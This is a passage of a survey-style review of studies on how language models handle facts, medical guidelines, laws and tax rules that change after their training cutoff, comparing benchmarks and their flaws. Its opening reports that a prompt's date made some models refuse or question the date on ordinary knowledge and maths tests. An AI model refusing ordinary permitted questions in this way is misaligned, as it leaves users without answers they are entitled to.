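Refusals can even depend on the date in the prompt rather than on what the model knows. Chat software often puts today's date in the prompt, and the standard format for Llama models places it directly below the model's cutoff date. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) varied the date given as today's and found that some dates made Llama models refuse or question the date in 11% to 52% of their replies, even on standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Other models whose prompts also contained both dates had no significant loss of accuracy.

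Qian and colleagues found a related effect when they told GPT-5 to answer as if the date were earlier. The share of answers the model claimed to know fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy stayed about the same (76% against 75%).

### Does confidence fall when knowledge runs out?

A model either abstains or answers, but its confidence can fall gradually. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared confidence before and after the cutoff more directly in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They turned scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions, some of which asked the model to pick the approach that would solve a given problem. The model might have read about advances made before its cutoff, but it had to predict later ones.

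The team split 500 advances this way for three models. The table shows the multiple-choice results without web search, with the value before the cutoff listed first. The study reports the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the confidence column is accuracy plus that gap.

| Model and cutoff | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, August 2025 | 85%, 82% | 85%, 82% | 0.040, 0.041 | 0.114, 0.133 |
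| Claude Sonnet 4.5, January 2025 | 77%, 72% | 72%, 71% | 0.074, 0.040 | 0.166, 0.202 |
| DeepSeek R1, July 2024 | 67%, 57% | 92%, 90% | 0.252, 0.332 | 0.279, 0.353 |

DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, but its confidence fell by only one or two, so its overconfidence grew from 25 points to 33. Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidence also hardly changed. It had been underconfident before the cutoff, so the drop in accuracy, by coincidence, brought its accuracy closer to its confidence. Its ECE almost halved even though its Brier score got worse. A developer who looked only at ECE would wrongly conclude that the model had become more reliable. GPT-5.4's confidence fell by about as much as its accuracy, as it should, but both changes were small.

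Chance could explain much of this. Only 123 of the 500 advances came after GPT-5.4's cutoff, and only 119 came before DeepSeek R1's. On the study's full set of questions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell by three points rather than ten.

Results on the other question types are harder to interpret. When Wu and colleagues asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date, GPT-5.4 was right 49% of the time before its cutoff and 53% after, both close to chance. The model seems not to have learned about most of these advances in training, so there was no reason to expect its confidence to fall at the cutoff.

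The study also scores calibration separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", so a model that tends to say "no" looks badly overconfident on the "yes" questions and much better on the "no" questions. On questions from before its cutoff, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was overconfident by 40 points when the answer was "yes", but by only 5 when it was "no".

On questions about when an advance would happen, DeepSeek R1's overconfidence shrank from 49 points to 28 after the cutoff. But its average confidence fell only from about 65% to 63%, so most of the improvement came from guesses closer to the true date.

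A better test would use questions on which accuracy falls sharply. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 47 points on such questions in FinCutBench, but the benchmark's main tests record answers and abstentions rather than probabilities.

### How fast should confidence fall?

If the rules in a field change at a steady rate, simple arithmetic shows how much less confident a model should be as it ages. Let r be the rate of change per year and t the number of years since the model's knowledge ended. Then a fraction e^(−rt) of the rules still hold, and:

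Confidence now = confidence at the cutoff × e^(−rt)

If r is 10% a year, about 86% of the rules still hold after 18 months. A model that was rightly 95% confident at its cutoff should then be about 82% confident. If it still claims 95%, it is overconfident by 13 percentage points. (If exactly a tenth of the remaining rules change each year, the fraction is 0.9 to the power 1.5, or 85%, and confidence should be 81%.)

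The table shows where a confidence of 95% should end up at different rates of change.

| Rate of change | After 6 months | After 18 months | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 94% | 92% | 89% |
| 10% a year | 90% | 82% | 70% |
| 30% a year | 82% | 61% | 39% |

The formula assumes that any change to a rule makes the old answer wrong. This is often too pessimistic. If a government raises the income limit for a benefit from £10,000 to £12,000, someone who earns £50,000 still doesn't qualify. The formula also assumes that the model's wrong answers stay wrong, which is nearly always true.

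A bigger problem is that rules change at different rates. Suppose half the rules in a field never change and the other half change at 20% a year. After 18 months, 87% of all the rules still hold, close to the 86% for a uniform rate of 10%. But the right confidence is still 95% for the stable rules and only 70% for the others. A model that assigned 82% confidence to every rule would be nearly calibrated overall, but underconfident about the stable rules and overconfident about the others.

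Rules also tend to change in bursts, because one statute or revised guideline can replace dozens of them on the same day. Suppose a parliament rewrites its whole tenancy code once every ten years, and a model is right 95% of the time about the version it learned. If nobody knows when the next rewrite is due, there is a 15% chance that it falls within any 18-month period, so a confidence of about 81% is reasonable for a model whose knowledge is 18 months old. But because the model stays 95% accurate until the rewrite and may be wrong about almost everything afterwards, the 81% is right only as an average over many such codes. When the date of a change is known in advance, as with tax thresholds that reset every January, the model should keep its full confidence until that date and then lower it sharply.

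The formula also needs the right starting date. If a model's knowledge of a topic began to fade eight months before its declared cutoff, as Claude Haiku 5.5's financial knowledge did, its confidence after 18 months should be about 76% instead of 82%. A model that used its own account of its cutoff would have too little confidence. GPT-OSS-120B gave a date two years too early, which would cut its confidence by a further 18%. The software around the model is better placed to apply the correction because it can look up today's date and store a measured cutoff for each topic.

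### Predicting how long a statement stays true

Someone still has to estimate how quickly facts change. In *Chronocept*, Goel, Pandey and colleagues (2025) tried to use a statement's wording to predict how long it stays valid. They had an OpenAI model write 1,254 single sentences and 524 short passages. Students then drew a curve for each one, showing when it was most likely to be valid, how long it would stay valid and whether its validity would fade faster than it had built up. The time axis is logarithmic so that the same chart can show minutes and decades.

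The best models explained only about 13% of the variation in the curves. The statements are also very different from those that matter in advice. One passage is about people discussing a philosophical concept, and the average position of the curves for single sentences corresponds to roughly three hours after publication. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their curves can't represent seasonal facts and that the data don't mark which statements are permanently true.

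The paper also wrongly uses the area under the curve between two dates as the probability that a statement stays valid for that whole period. That area grows as the period gets longer, but the probability of staying valid throughout cannot increase. A survival curve, which gives the probability that a rule hasn't changed after a given time, would suit advice better. The factor e^(−rt) is the simplest example, and a developer could fit a more realistic curve to past changes in each area of law or medicine.

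Questions about the past require a different skill, matching a fact to the period when it was true. Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, tested this with TimeStress, a set of 2,003 facts that have a start and an end date. They measured whether a model gave the answer a higher probability when the question contained a right date than when it contained a wrong one. For example, "Barack Obama" should be a more probable answer to who was US president in 2011 than in 1998. The five best of the 18 open models were right in 72% to 83% of comparisons. But even the most consistent model, a version of Gemma 2 27B, was right in every comparison for only 6% of the facts.

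That standard is very strict because each fact has an average of 11 correct dates and 74 incorrect ones, and a single mistake counts as failure. The models also date from 2024. Even so, an error rate of about one in five on well-known facts is a bad sign for someone who is disputing an old tax bill and needs the rules for that exact year.

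## How does medical advice go wrong as guidelines change?

The 2025 US guideline on high blood pressure lowered the threshold for recommending medication to people with mildly raised pressure (130–139 over 80–89). The previous guideline recommended drugs only if their risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years was at least 10%, while the new one recommends them at 7.5% or above. A 57-year-old man in this group with a risk of 8.4% now qualifies for medication, but a model that relies on the old threshold will recommend only lifestyle changes.

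In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) included this case in a test of 630 patient scenarios based on recently revised advice in BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors. Seven of Google's Gemini Flash models, up to version 3.8, wrote care plans without web search, and on average 70.9% of the plans followed the current advice. The models often fell back on superseded advice, but the 29.1% of plans that didn't follow current advice also include ordinary mistakes. To tell the two apart, a test has to include the old answer as well as the new one. Three benchmarks do this, and how informative each one is depends largely on where its old answers come from.

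### Two editions of the same guideline

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 exam-style questions built from guidelines that the same organisation issued on the same topic in different years. A language model compared the texts, picked out recommendations that had changed and wrote a question about each. The answer options are the current answer, the outdated one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know".

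One question describes a 45-year-old Korean woman with a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, a large waist, diabetes and a fatty liver, and asks how to classify her under the 2024 guideline of the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity. Under that guideline, her waist measurement confirms excess fat, and she has clinical obesity. She would not be obese under the 2022 edition, which set the threshold at a BMI of 25.

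The table gives the results for seven of the 14 models. MedGemma is Google's family of medical models.

| Model | Current answer | Superseded answer | Other wrong answer | "I don't know" | Invalid reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 24.4% | 0.1% |
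| MedGemma 4B | 60.1% | 25.0% | 14.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.3% | 15.9% | 6.2% | 31.6% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6% | 23.8% | 16.1% | 0.5% | 0% |

When GPT-5 chose a wrong medical answer, it chose the superseded one 84% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three wrong answers. This is good evidence that a model's mistakes tend to follow old guidance, though the other wrong answers are sometimes easy to rule out. In the obesity question, for example, one of them is to diagnose obesity from the waist measurement while ignoring BMI and all the woman's other conditions.

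The current answer can also be too easy to spot. In a question about safety checklists for radiotherapy, it is the longest and most thorough option, and it repeats plans mentioned in the question. A model could pick it from these cues alone, so GPT-5's score of 70.7% may overstate how well it recalls current guidelines.

Some of TempoMed-Bench's answer key may also be wrong, because older advice may still be valid if the newer document merely covers a related topic. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) reused the benchmark's collection of guidelines in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. They warn that the collection's links don't always join a guideline to its direct successor, and they kept only the links with clear evidence of a revision.

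Models differ greatly in how often they abstain. GPT-4.1 never chose "I don't know", while the older GPT-4o chose it more than a third of the time. Per 100 questions, GPT-4o gave about 26 fewer right answers than GPT-4.1 and 11 fewer wrong ones. Its caution is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a right one does good. GPT-5 rarely abstained when it should have, choosing "I don't know" on only about one in eight of the questions it didn't get right (excluding invalid replies).

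### Why does accuracy fall gradually?

Guan and colleagues also sorted the questions by the year of the newer guideline, from 2008 to 2026. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the models' knowledge cutoffs. Accuracy on LLMLagBench's news questions, by contrast, dropped suddenly.

The kind of question probably helps explain why accuracy doesn't drop suddenly at the training cutoff. Nobody can know an election result in advance, but a new guideline usually draws on trials published years earlier. A model trained on reports of those trials may pick the new recommendation even if the guideline wasn't in its training data. This doesn't explain why accuracy declines over the many years before the cutoff.

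Guan and colleagues suggest that people cite older guidelines more, so these appear more often in training data. They didn't test this, but Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, found some support for it. They searched the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, for the titles of medical reviews and found fewer mentions of newer reviews. On their MedRevQA benchmark of 16,501 questions drawn from such reviews, five models' average score was lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it. The decline began around 2017, so the models' 2023 cutoffs can't explain it.

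Newer questions might also be harder. Zeng and colleagues gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B, an old recommendation and extracts from the new guideline, then asked it for an updated recommendation. The task didn't require recall, yet the model did worse when the new recommendation was longer. Each standard deviation of extra length roughly halved the odds that its answer included every important part of the change. If guidelines have become longer and more detailed, accuracy would be lower on newer ones even if people cited old and new ones equally often.

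The results from Bergamaschi and colleagues allow a rough check. The table gives the average over their seven models, with and without the correct guideline in the prompt.

| Scenarios | No guideline | Correct guideline |
|---|---|---|
| General (3,200) | 77.4% | 86.9% |
| Recently revised advice (630) | 70.9% | 85.9% |

The models did 6.5 percentage points worse on the revised advice without the guideline, but only one point worse with it. If the revised scenarios were much harder in themselves, a larger gap should have remained, so the models seem mainly to have lacked the new information.

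This check doesn't show why the models lacked it. BMJ Best Practice made these revisions after December 2025, probably too late for some of the models to have learned them in training. The check also compares revised advice with general advice, rather than advice from one year with advice from the next. To test the citation explanation directly, researchers would have to compare often-cited and rarely cited guidelines from the same year.

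### Asking about an earlier edition

Medical questions, too, can be about past guidance, as when a lawyer needs to know whether a doctor's decision in 2022 followed the guidelines then in force. Guan and colleagues tested this by changing the year in each question to that of the earlier edition, which made the superseded answer correct. The models' accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of their accuracy on the current edition.

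When a model wrongly answers a question about the guidance in force in an earlier year, it may have forgotten that guidance during training. It could also be ignoring the year and choosing whatever treatment now seems best. A model that ignores dates might need only clearer instructions, while one that has forgotten the old guideline needs to be given the document. Reporting how often each model chose the current answer to these questions would help to distinguish the two explanations.

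In another test, models had to agree or disagree with the old and new versions of a recommendation for every year from 2000 to 2026. Ideally, a model would agree with the old version until the guideline changed and with the new version afterwards. GPT-5 switched at the right time in 3.6% of cases, and 78.2% of its answer patterns were irregular, sometimes switching back and forth from one year to the next. MedGemma 4B had fewer irregular patterns (34.5%), mostly because it often agreed with both versions in every year.

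These figures are less damning than they look. The percentages suggest that there were only 55 cases, so 3.6% would be two cases. Each case involves 54 answers, and one stray answer seems enough to make the pattern irregular. For full marks, a model must also agree with the old version for 2000, even if the organisation didn't publish that version until 2018, so a model that knew the publication date would lose marks.

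Guan and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 access to search through two biomedical systems, ToolUniverse and Biomni. The effect ranged from a loss of 3.15 percentage points to a gain of 14.14, and both extremes came from GPT-5. Biomni lowered its accuracy on current guidelines from 79.7% to 76.6%, while ToolUniverse raised its accuracy on earlier editions from 37.7% to 51.9%. (The starting figure of 79.7% is higher than the 70.7% in the main test. It is about what GPT-5 would score there if invalid replies and abstentions didn't count.)

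They attribute a typical failure to conflicting documents. When asked about follow-up after treatment for a digestive tract tumour, the model found the right Spanish guideline along with several other pages. However, the published log shows only the guideline's abstract and short search excerpts. One excerpt calls for closer follow-up in the two years after patients stop taking the drug imatinib, so the model may have seen only part of the recommendation it needed.

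### When researchers write the outdated advice

In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) built DriftMedQA from 195 current recommendations on HIV and diabetes. They wrote an "outdated" version of each by changing one element, such as the age group, the drug or the strength of the advice, so DriftMedQA contains no real superseded advice. One sample change moves a threshold for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, from 6.5% to 7.0%.

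A language model then wrote 11 patient scenarios for each version, 4,290 in all. Ten of the 11 add a social or psychological factor, such as a patient who has diagnosed themselves. A scenario for the altered threshold might pair such a patient with the question of whether 7.0% is the right cutoff. The tested model must endorse or reject the advice, and in this example it should reject it.

GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the altered advice. Its 65% average across the two was the best of the seven models, but a model that endorsed everything would get 50%. Ministral-8B, a small open model, rejected 80% of the altered advice. Its average was below the third-placed model's 60%, so it endorsed at most about 40% of the current advice. Some of the difference between these models therefore comes from how readily they endorse any advice, rather than from their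 medical knowledge.

A model can't have learned DriftMedQA's altered advice as an old rule unless that advice happens to match real former guidance. DriftMedQA therefore tests whether models notice small but important errors in medical advice. This matters for safety, since a patient may well ask a chatbot to confirm something they half remember, but failing the test isn't evidence that a model relies on outdated training data.

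Wu and colleagues also measured how often a model contradicts itself. Their conflict ratio is the share of pairs in which the model endorsed both versions, out of those in which it endorsed at least one. For example, if a model endorses both versions in 50 pairs, only the current version in 40 and neither in 10, its ratio is 50/90, or 0.56. Pairs in which it rejects both versions don't count, so a model can get a low ratio by rejecting nearly everything. Ministral-8B had the lowest ratio, at 0.34. Larger models didn't reliably have lower ratios, and Qwen2.5-72B contradicted itself more than Qwen2.5-7B on most kinds of change.

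One of the two remedies tested was retrieval, which added the two most similar recommendations from the list of 195 current ones to the prompt. The other was preference training, which shows a model two responses to the same advice and makes the correct one more probable relative to the other. The table shows the conflict ratios for two small models.

| Model | Neither | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
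| Ministral-8B | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

Retrieval made all the models endorse more of the current advice but made these two contradict themselves more often, probably because the retrieved recommendation looks almost identical to the altered one, and a model that misses the difference takes it as support for the altered version. Preference training alone barely helped Llama 3 8B, whose ratio fell to 0.43. Combining the training with retrieval worked much better, perhaps because the training had taught the models which differences to look for.

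The training results give little evidence of how the models would handle next year's guidelines, because Wu and colleagues trained them until they got all 195 pairs right, then tested them on scenarios about the same pairs. The retrieval system also held only those current recommendations, so it never had to choose between an old guideline and a new one.

Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B on cancer recommendations it had got wrong, then tested it on separate material by having it assign a stage to cases from a US cancer registry. Accuracy rose from 57.6% to 64.8% when the model was trained to match several similar patients to a shared list of answers, and to 62.7% when the same updates were written as short-answer questions. The best-trained model's score fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on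 an older lung cancer test whose answer key was largely out of date, but rose from 44.8% to 58.4% on lung cancer cases with a current key.

Real revisions can be as subtle as the invented ones. In the test by Zeng and colleagues, Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 10.7% of cases where the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, compared with 3.0% where the guideline had added new advice. The strongest model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave a clinically correct recommendation in 91.6% of cases, but only 77.9% of its answers included every important part of the revision. An answer can therefore look up to date but omit, for instance, which patients the new advice applies to.

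### Verdicts that changed between reviews

Vladika and colleagues took their questions from Cochrane reviews, which combine the best available studies on a medical question and are often revised. Each question has one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. The MedChangeQA benchmark consists of the 512 questions whose verdict changed between versions of a review.

One of these questions is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary infections in children. In 2011, the reviewers called for better studies, so the verdict was "not enough information". By 2019, they had concluded that antibiotics may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly, and the verdict became "supported".

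The team scored eight models' answers twice, once against the old verdicts and once against the latest ones. They used the F1 score, averaged over the three verdicts. For each verdict, F1 combines how often a model is right when it gives that verdict with the share of that verdict's cases it finds. Scores here run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Model | F1, old verdicts | F1, latest verdicts | Difference | Answers matching the old verdict |
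|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | −3.0 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | −0.2 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | +7.4 | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | −4.8 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | −1.7 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | +3.9 | 32.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | −2.8 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | −1.0 | 37.1% |

(The paper prints differences of +2.9 for OLMo 2 and −1.5 for BioMistral, which don't match its own scores.)

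Six of the eight models did better on the old verdicts, but the scores are too weak to support Vladika and colleagues' conclusion that all eight rely on outdated knowledge. Guessing at random among the three verdicts would give an F1 of about 33 on either set, which is close to what most of the models got. With 512 questions, random guesses would also match the old verdict a third of the time, give or take four percentage points. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Mistral 24B were clearly above that range, but Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 were not.

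The mix of verdicts also distorts the comparison. "Not enough information" was the old verdict for 237 questions but the latest one for only 160. A model that always gave this answer would match 46% of the old verdicts and 31% of the latest ones, so it would look outdated even if it had memorized no old verdicts. A model that always answered "supported" would match 30% of the old verdicts and 43% of the latest ones, so it would look up to date. Llama 3.3's apparent advantage could come from a preference for firm answers.

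When asked whether probiotics protect very premature babies from a serious bowel disease, Mistral 24B said yes and cited a 2014 Cochrane review. The 2023 version of that review called for more large trials, and the verdict changed to "not enough information". The new evidence made the old answer less certain without showing that it was wrong, so a model that is still as sure as the 2014 reviewers were is overconfident.

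Retrieval helped here, though not enough. The team added the abstract of the top result from PubMed, a database of medical papers, to five models' prompts. This raised their F1 scores on the latest verdicts by 3.2 to 16.2 points. Qwen2.5-7B, which had scored lowest, gained the most but still reached only 42.2.

### Which of these tests measured confidence?

None of the three benchmarks recorded a model's confidence. They differ in whether a model could decline to answer, which is the nearest substitute.

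| Benchmark | Source of the old answer | Way to decline |
|---|---|---|
| TempoMed-Bench | Earlier edition of a guideline | "I don't know" |
| DriftMedQA | Current advice, altered by researchers | None |
| MedChangeQA | Earlier version of a review | "Not enough information" |

In MedChangeQA, "not enough information" means that the research doesn't settle the question, and it is often the correct answer. Choosing it therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned the evidence. Only TempoMed-Bench gives models a separate way to answer that they don't know, and only its results clearly show that models choose superseded answers more often than other wrong answers.

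Even there, nobody knows how confident the models were. GPT-5's superseded answers would be much less dangerous at 50% confidence than at 95%, because software could withhold low-confidence answers or warn the user. If models see old guidance more often in training, they may be just as confident in it as in current guidance. Researchers could test this by asking models for a probability with each TempoMed-Bench answer and comparing the average for current and superseded choices. If the averages were close, a confidence threshold would do little to stop outdated advice from reaching patients.

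## How does legal and financial advice go wrong as rules change?

Someone in a legal dispute may need a rule that is no longer in force, whereas a patient nearly always needs the current guideline. Under the principle of non-retroactivity, the law in force when the relevant events happened usually governs a case, even if a court hears it years later. There are exceptions, such as in China, where courts can apply parts of the 2021 Civil Code to earlier events to fill gaps in the old law or to protect people's rights better. A legal question therefore always has an as-of date, which the person asking often mentions only in passing, as the day they signed a contract or sent an email.

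When a rule changes, a model may apply the old rule to later events because it never learned about the change, or apply the new rule to earlier events because it ignores the dates.

### Old rules applied to new events

A German tenant receives notice of termination on 10 February 2025, can't find another home, and emails the landlord on 20 February to object on grounds of hardship. The landlord rejects the objection because it isn't a letter signed by hand. Before 1 January 2025, the landlord would have been right, since section 574b of the German Civil Code required written form, which means a handwritten signature. The section now requires only "text form", a readable declaration on a durable medium that names the person making it. An email qualifies, so the objection is valid. If a model relied on the old rule, its advice to the tenant would wrongly treat the objection as invalid.

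The example comes from a benchmark in *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026). A Gemini model wrote 697 questions from dated versions of six German statutes, and two senior law students and a qualified lawyer accepted 312 of them. They rejected a question if, for example, both versions of the law led to the same result. Of the accepted questions, 115 concern amendments made after 1 November 2024, too late for ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to have learned them in training.

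The team tested both models without documents, with web search and with two retrieval systems. Both retrieval systems extract the date from the question and search only the versions of the law in force on that date. One looks for passages similar to the question, and the other has the model pick provisions from the statute's table of contents. The percentages below count only answers that got full marks from an automatic judge, which agreed well with a legal expert on a sample.

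| Model and set-up | Right outcome | Correct reasoning | Right version of the law | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, no documents | 40% | 0% | 14% | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, web search | 47% | 3% | 17% | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, date-filtered retrieval | 83% | 46–50% | 73–75% | 1–2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, no documents | 24% | 0% | 5% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, web search | 63% | 17% | 56% | 0 |
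| Claude Sonnet 3.7, date-filtered retrieval | 83–87% | 50–51% | 70–71% | 0–2 |

ChatGPT-5.1's 40% score without documents overstates how well it did. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would get about half of those right. The model reached the right outcome on 46 questions but got full marks for the version of the law on only 16, so at least 30 of its right outcomes rested on a version that was wrong or only partly right. A tenant who repeated such an answer to a landlord could be citing the wrong rule.

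The 0% for reasoning, however, makes the models look slightly worse than they were. Even with the right law in the prompt, they got full marks for reasoning only about half the time, and ChatGPT-5.1's average reasoning score without documents was about 0.2 out of 1.

The prompt told the models to answer only from the legal texts provided and to refuse if the information was insufficient. In the runs without documents, a model that followed the prompt literally would have refused every question. ChatGPT-5.1 never refused. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 times but still gave 65 answers without a fully correct outcome, almost as many as ChatGPT-5.1's 69, so its refusals did little to protect users from wrong answers.

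Date-filtered retrieval worked much better than web search, and accuracy dropped substantially when Prior and colleagues removed the date filter. These results are probably close to a best case, because every question states a date that simple software can find, while a real tenant might write "last month" or mention four different dates.

The method also needs an archive of past versions of the law. Germany has no official machine-readable archive, so the team used a private website. Building one with language models would be risky, because each mistake could add a wrong rule with a plausible date. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a test in which models had to apply amendments to the text of a statute. They produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments.

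### New rules applied to old events

An older version of the law governs the other 197 German questions. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful, but it would have been lawful after the law changed that August. In another, an auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The company can't recover the full loss because the law at the time capped the auditor's liability at €1 million. The cap is now €1.5 million.

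Without documents, ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 reached the right outcome on 35% to 50% of the questions about a single provision. Date-filtered retrieval raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 35% to about 80%, but DeepSeek's only from 37% to between 44% and 50%. ChatGPT-5.2 did slightly worse with web search than with no documents (47% against 50%). Web search scores were 0.20 to 0.24 higher (out of 1) for events since late October 2014 than for earlier ones. Prior and colleagues suspect that search engines favour the current text of a law.

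These scores don't show which version a model used when it was wrong. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, provide that evidence from China, where the Civil Code replaced several older statutes on 1 January 2021. They collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half of which applied the old statutes. The models read the facts and the plaintiff's claims and had to name the law that applied. For each case, the score is:

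Score = laws cited in the right version / laws cited by the model, the court or both

If the court applied the old Contract Law and the old Property Law, and the model cites the old Contract Law but uses the Civil Code's property rules, it scores 1/2. The table gives average scores for five of the nine models, which the team tested on samples of the cases. The last column shows scores when the prompt also included a reminder to consider when events happened and whether the law applies retroactively.

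| Model | New law governs | Old law governs | Old law governs, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Across the nine models, 69% to 94% of the errors came from citing the Civil Code when an older statute governed. Missing knowledge doesn't seem to be the main cause. When shown a provision and asked which statute it came from, the models were right 88% to 100% of the time. They also correctly answered more than 80% of the abstract questions about the Code's start date, though there were only 16 of those.

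Newer models do better but still have the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol's best score on old-law cases was 0.41, and Claude Opus 5.5's was 0.32. More reasoning didn't reliably help, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 0.41 at low effort to 0.33 at maximum.

Huang and colleagues tested the reminder only on old-law cases, so its effect is hard to interpret. It may have made the models better at working out which law applies, or it may only have pushed them towards old law, which would lower their scores on new-law cases. Gains on old-law cases can come with losses on new-law ones. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from no reasoning to medium effort, its old-law score rose from 0.12 to 0.41, while its new-law score fell from 0.79 to 0.68. The Civil Code kept much of the older statutes' content, so citing the wrong version doesn't always change who wins.

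For four open models, the team also measured how uncertain the model was about its next word whenever its reasoning mentioned a statute or its period of validity. A more detailed reminder raised Qwen3-30B's score from 0.02 to 0.45, and its uncertainty rose from 0.32 to 0.46, so the model had been more certain when it was nearly always wrong. This suggests that software that checks for low token probabilities might miss this kind of mistake, although certainty about the next word isn't the same as confidence in the final answer.

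Jung, Yoon and Cho (2026), in *CALRK-Bench*, found a similar gap in Korean law with a test that doesn't require the model to remember how the law changed. The model reads a summary of a judgment and a description of the later change, then picks the dates of the act and the trial that would lead to the same result. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5 was right 77% of the time when the new rule governed and 49% when the old one did. At minimal effort, it got only 5% of the old-rule questions right, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The bias isn't inevitable, since Gemini 3 Flash at low effort scored 82% on new-rule questions and 72% on old-rule ones. Old-rule questions can also be harder because the dates of both the act and the trial may matter.

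Another test in CALRK-Bench gives the model some statutes and asks whether it needs more to answer a client's question. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5 was right 97% of the time when nothing was missing, but 65% when it had only some of the necessary provisions. At minimal effort, its accuracy on the incomplete sets rose to 72%. Jung and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons more may fill the gap from memory and stop checking for missing provisions. Someone who pastes one section of a housing act into a chatbot could then get a confident answer that overlooks the section next to it.

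### When a court overrules a precedent

In common-law countries such as the US, courts can also change the law by overruling earlier decisions. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five models the full text of US Supreme Court opinions and asked which earlier cases each opinion had overruled. Across 236 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro named all the overruled cases 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%. GPT-5 scored 82% on opinions since 1954 but only 35% on the 17 from before 1882. The answer was always in the text, so the models had misread it, and a more recent training cutoff wouldn't have helped.

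The team then named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one. The right answer was always yes.

| Model | Yes (right) | No (wrong) | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 178 | 55 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 5 | 131 |

GPT-5 was right more often, but 24% of its definite answers were wrong, compared with 5% of Gemini's. GPT-5 gave 78 more right answers and 50 more wrong ones, so Gemini's caution is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. That seems likely for a lawyer who is about to rely on an overruled case in court. But a model that always answered yes would have got full marks, so the test can't measure how often models wrongly call a valid precedent overruled.

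### Tax rates and benefit limits

Tax rules change more often than most. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026) uses French tax law as its test case because finance acts amend it every year. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) recalculated 2,000 US tax returns from 2013 to 2022 under the law of other years, without using a language model. Applying the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1% on half of the returns, with a median error of $151. Applying 2022 law to the earlier returns changed the tax on about 90% of them, with a median error of $1,062. An adviser that always used the latest law could therefore harm someone amending an old return more than an adviser one year out of date would harm someone filing a new one.

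*norregel* (Nicolaysen, 2026) tests whether models can recall Norwegian tax rates, student-support rates, age limits and similar values for a given date. It has 916 questions and records each value's history, so outdated answers can be separated from other mistakes. On the 880 questions in the main analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the right value 46.7% of the time, an outdated one 6.5% of the time and some other wrong value 46.4% of the time.

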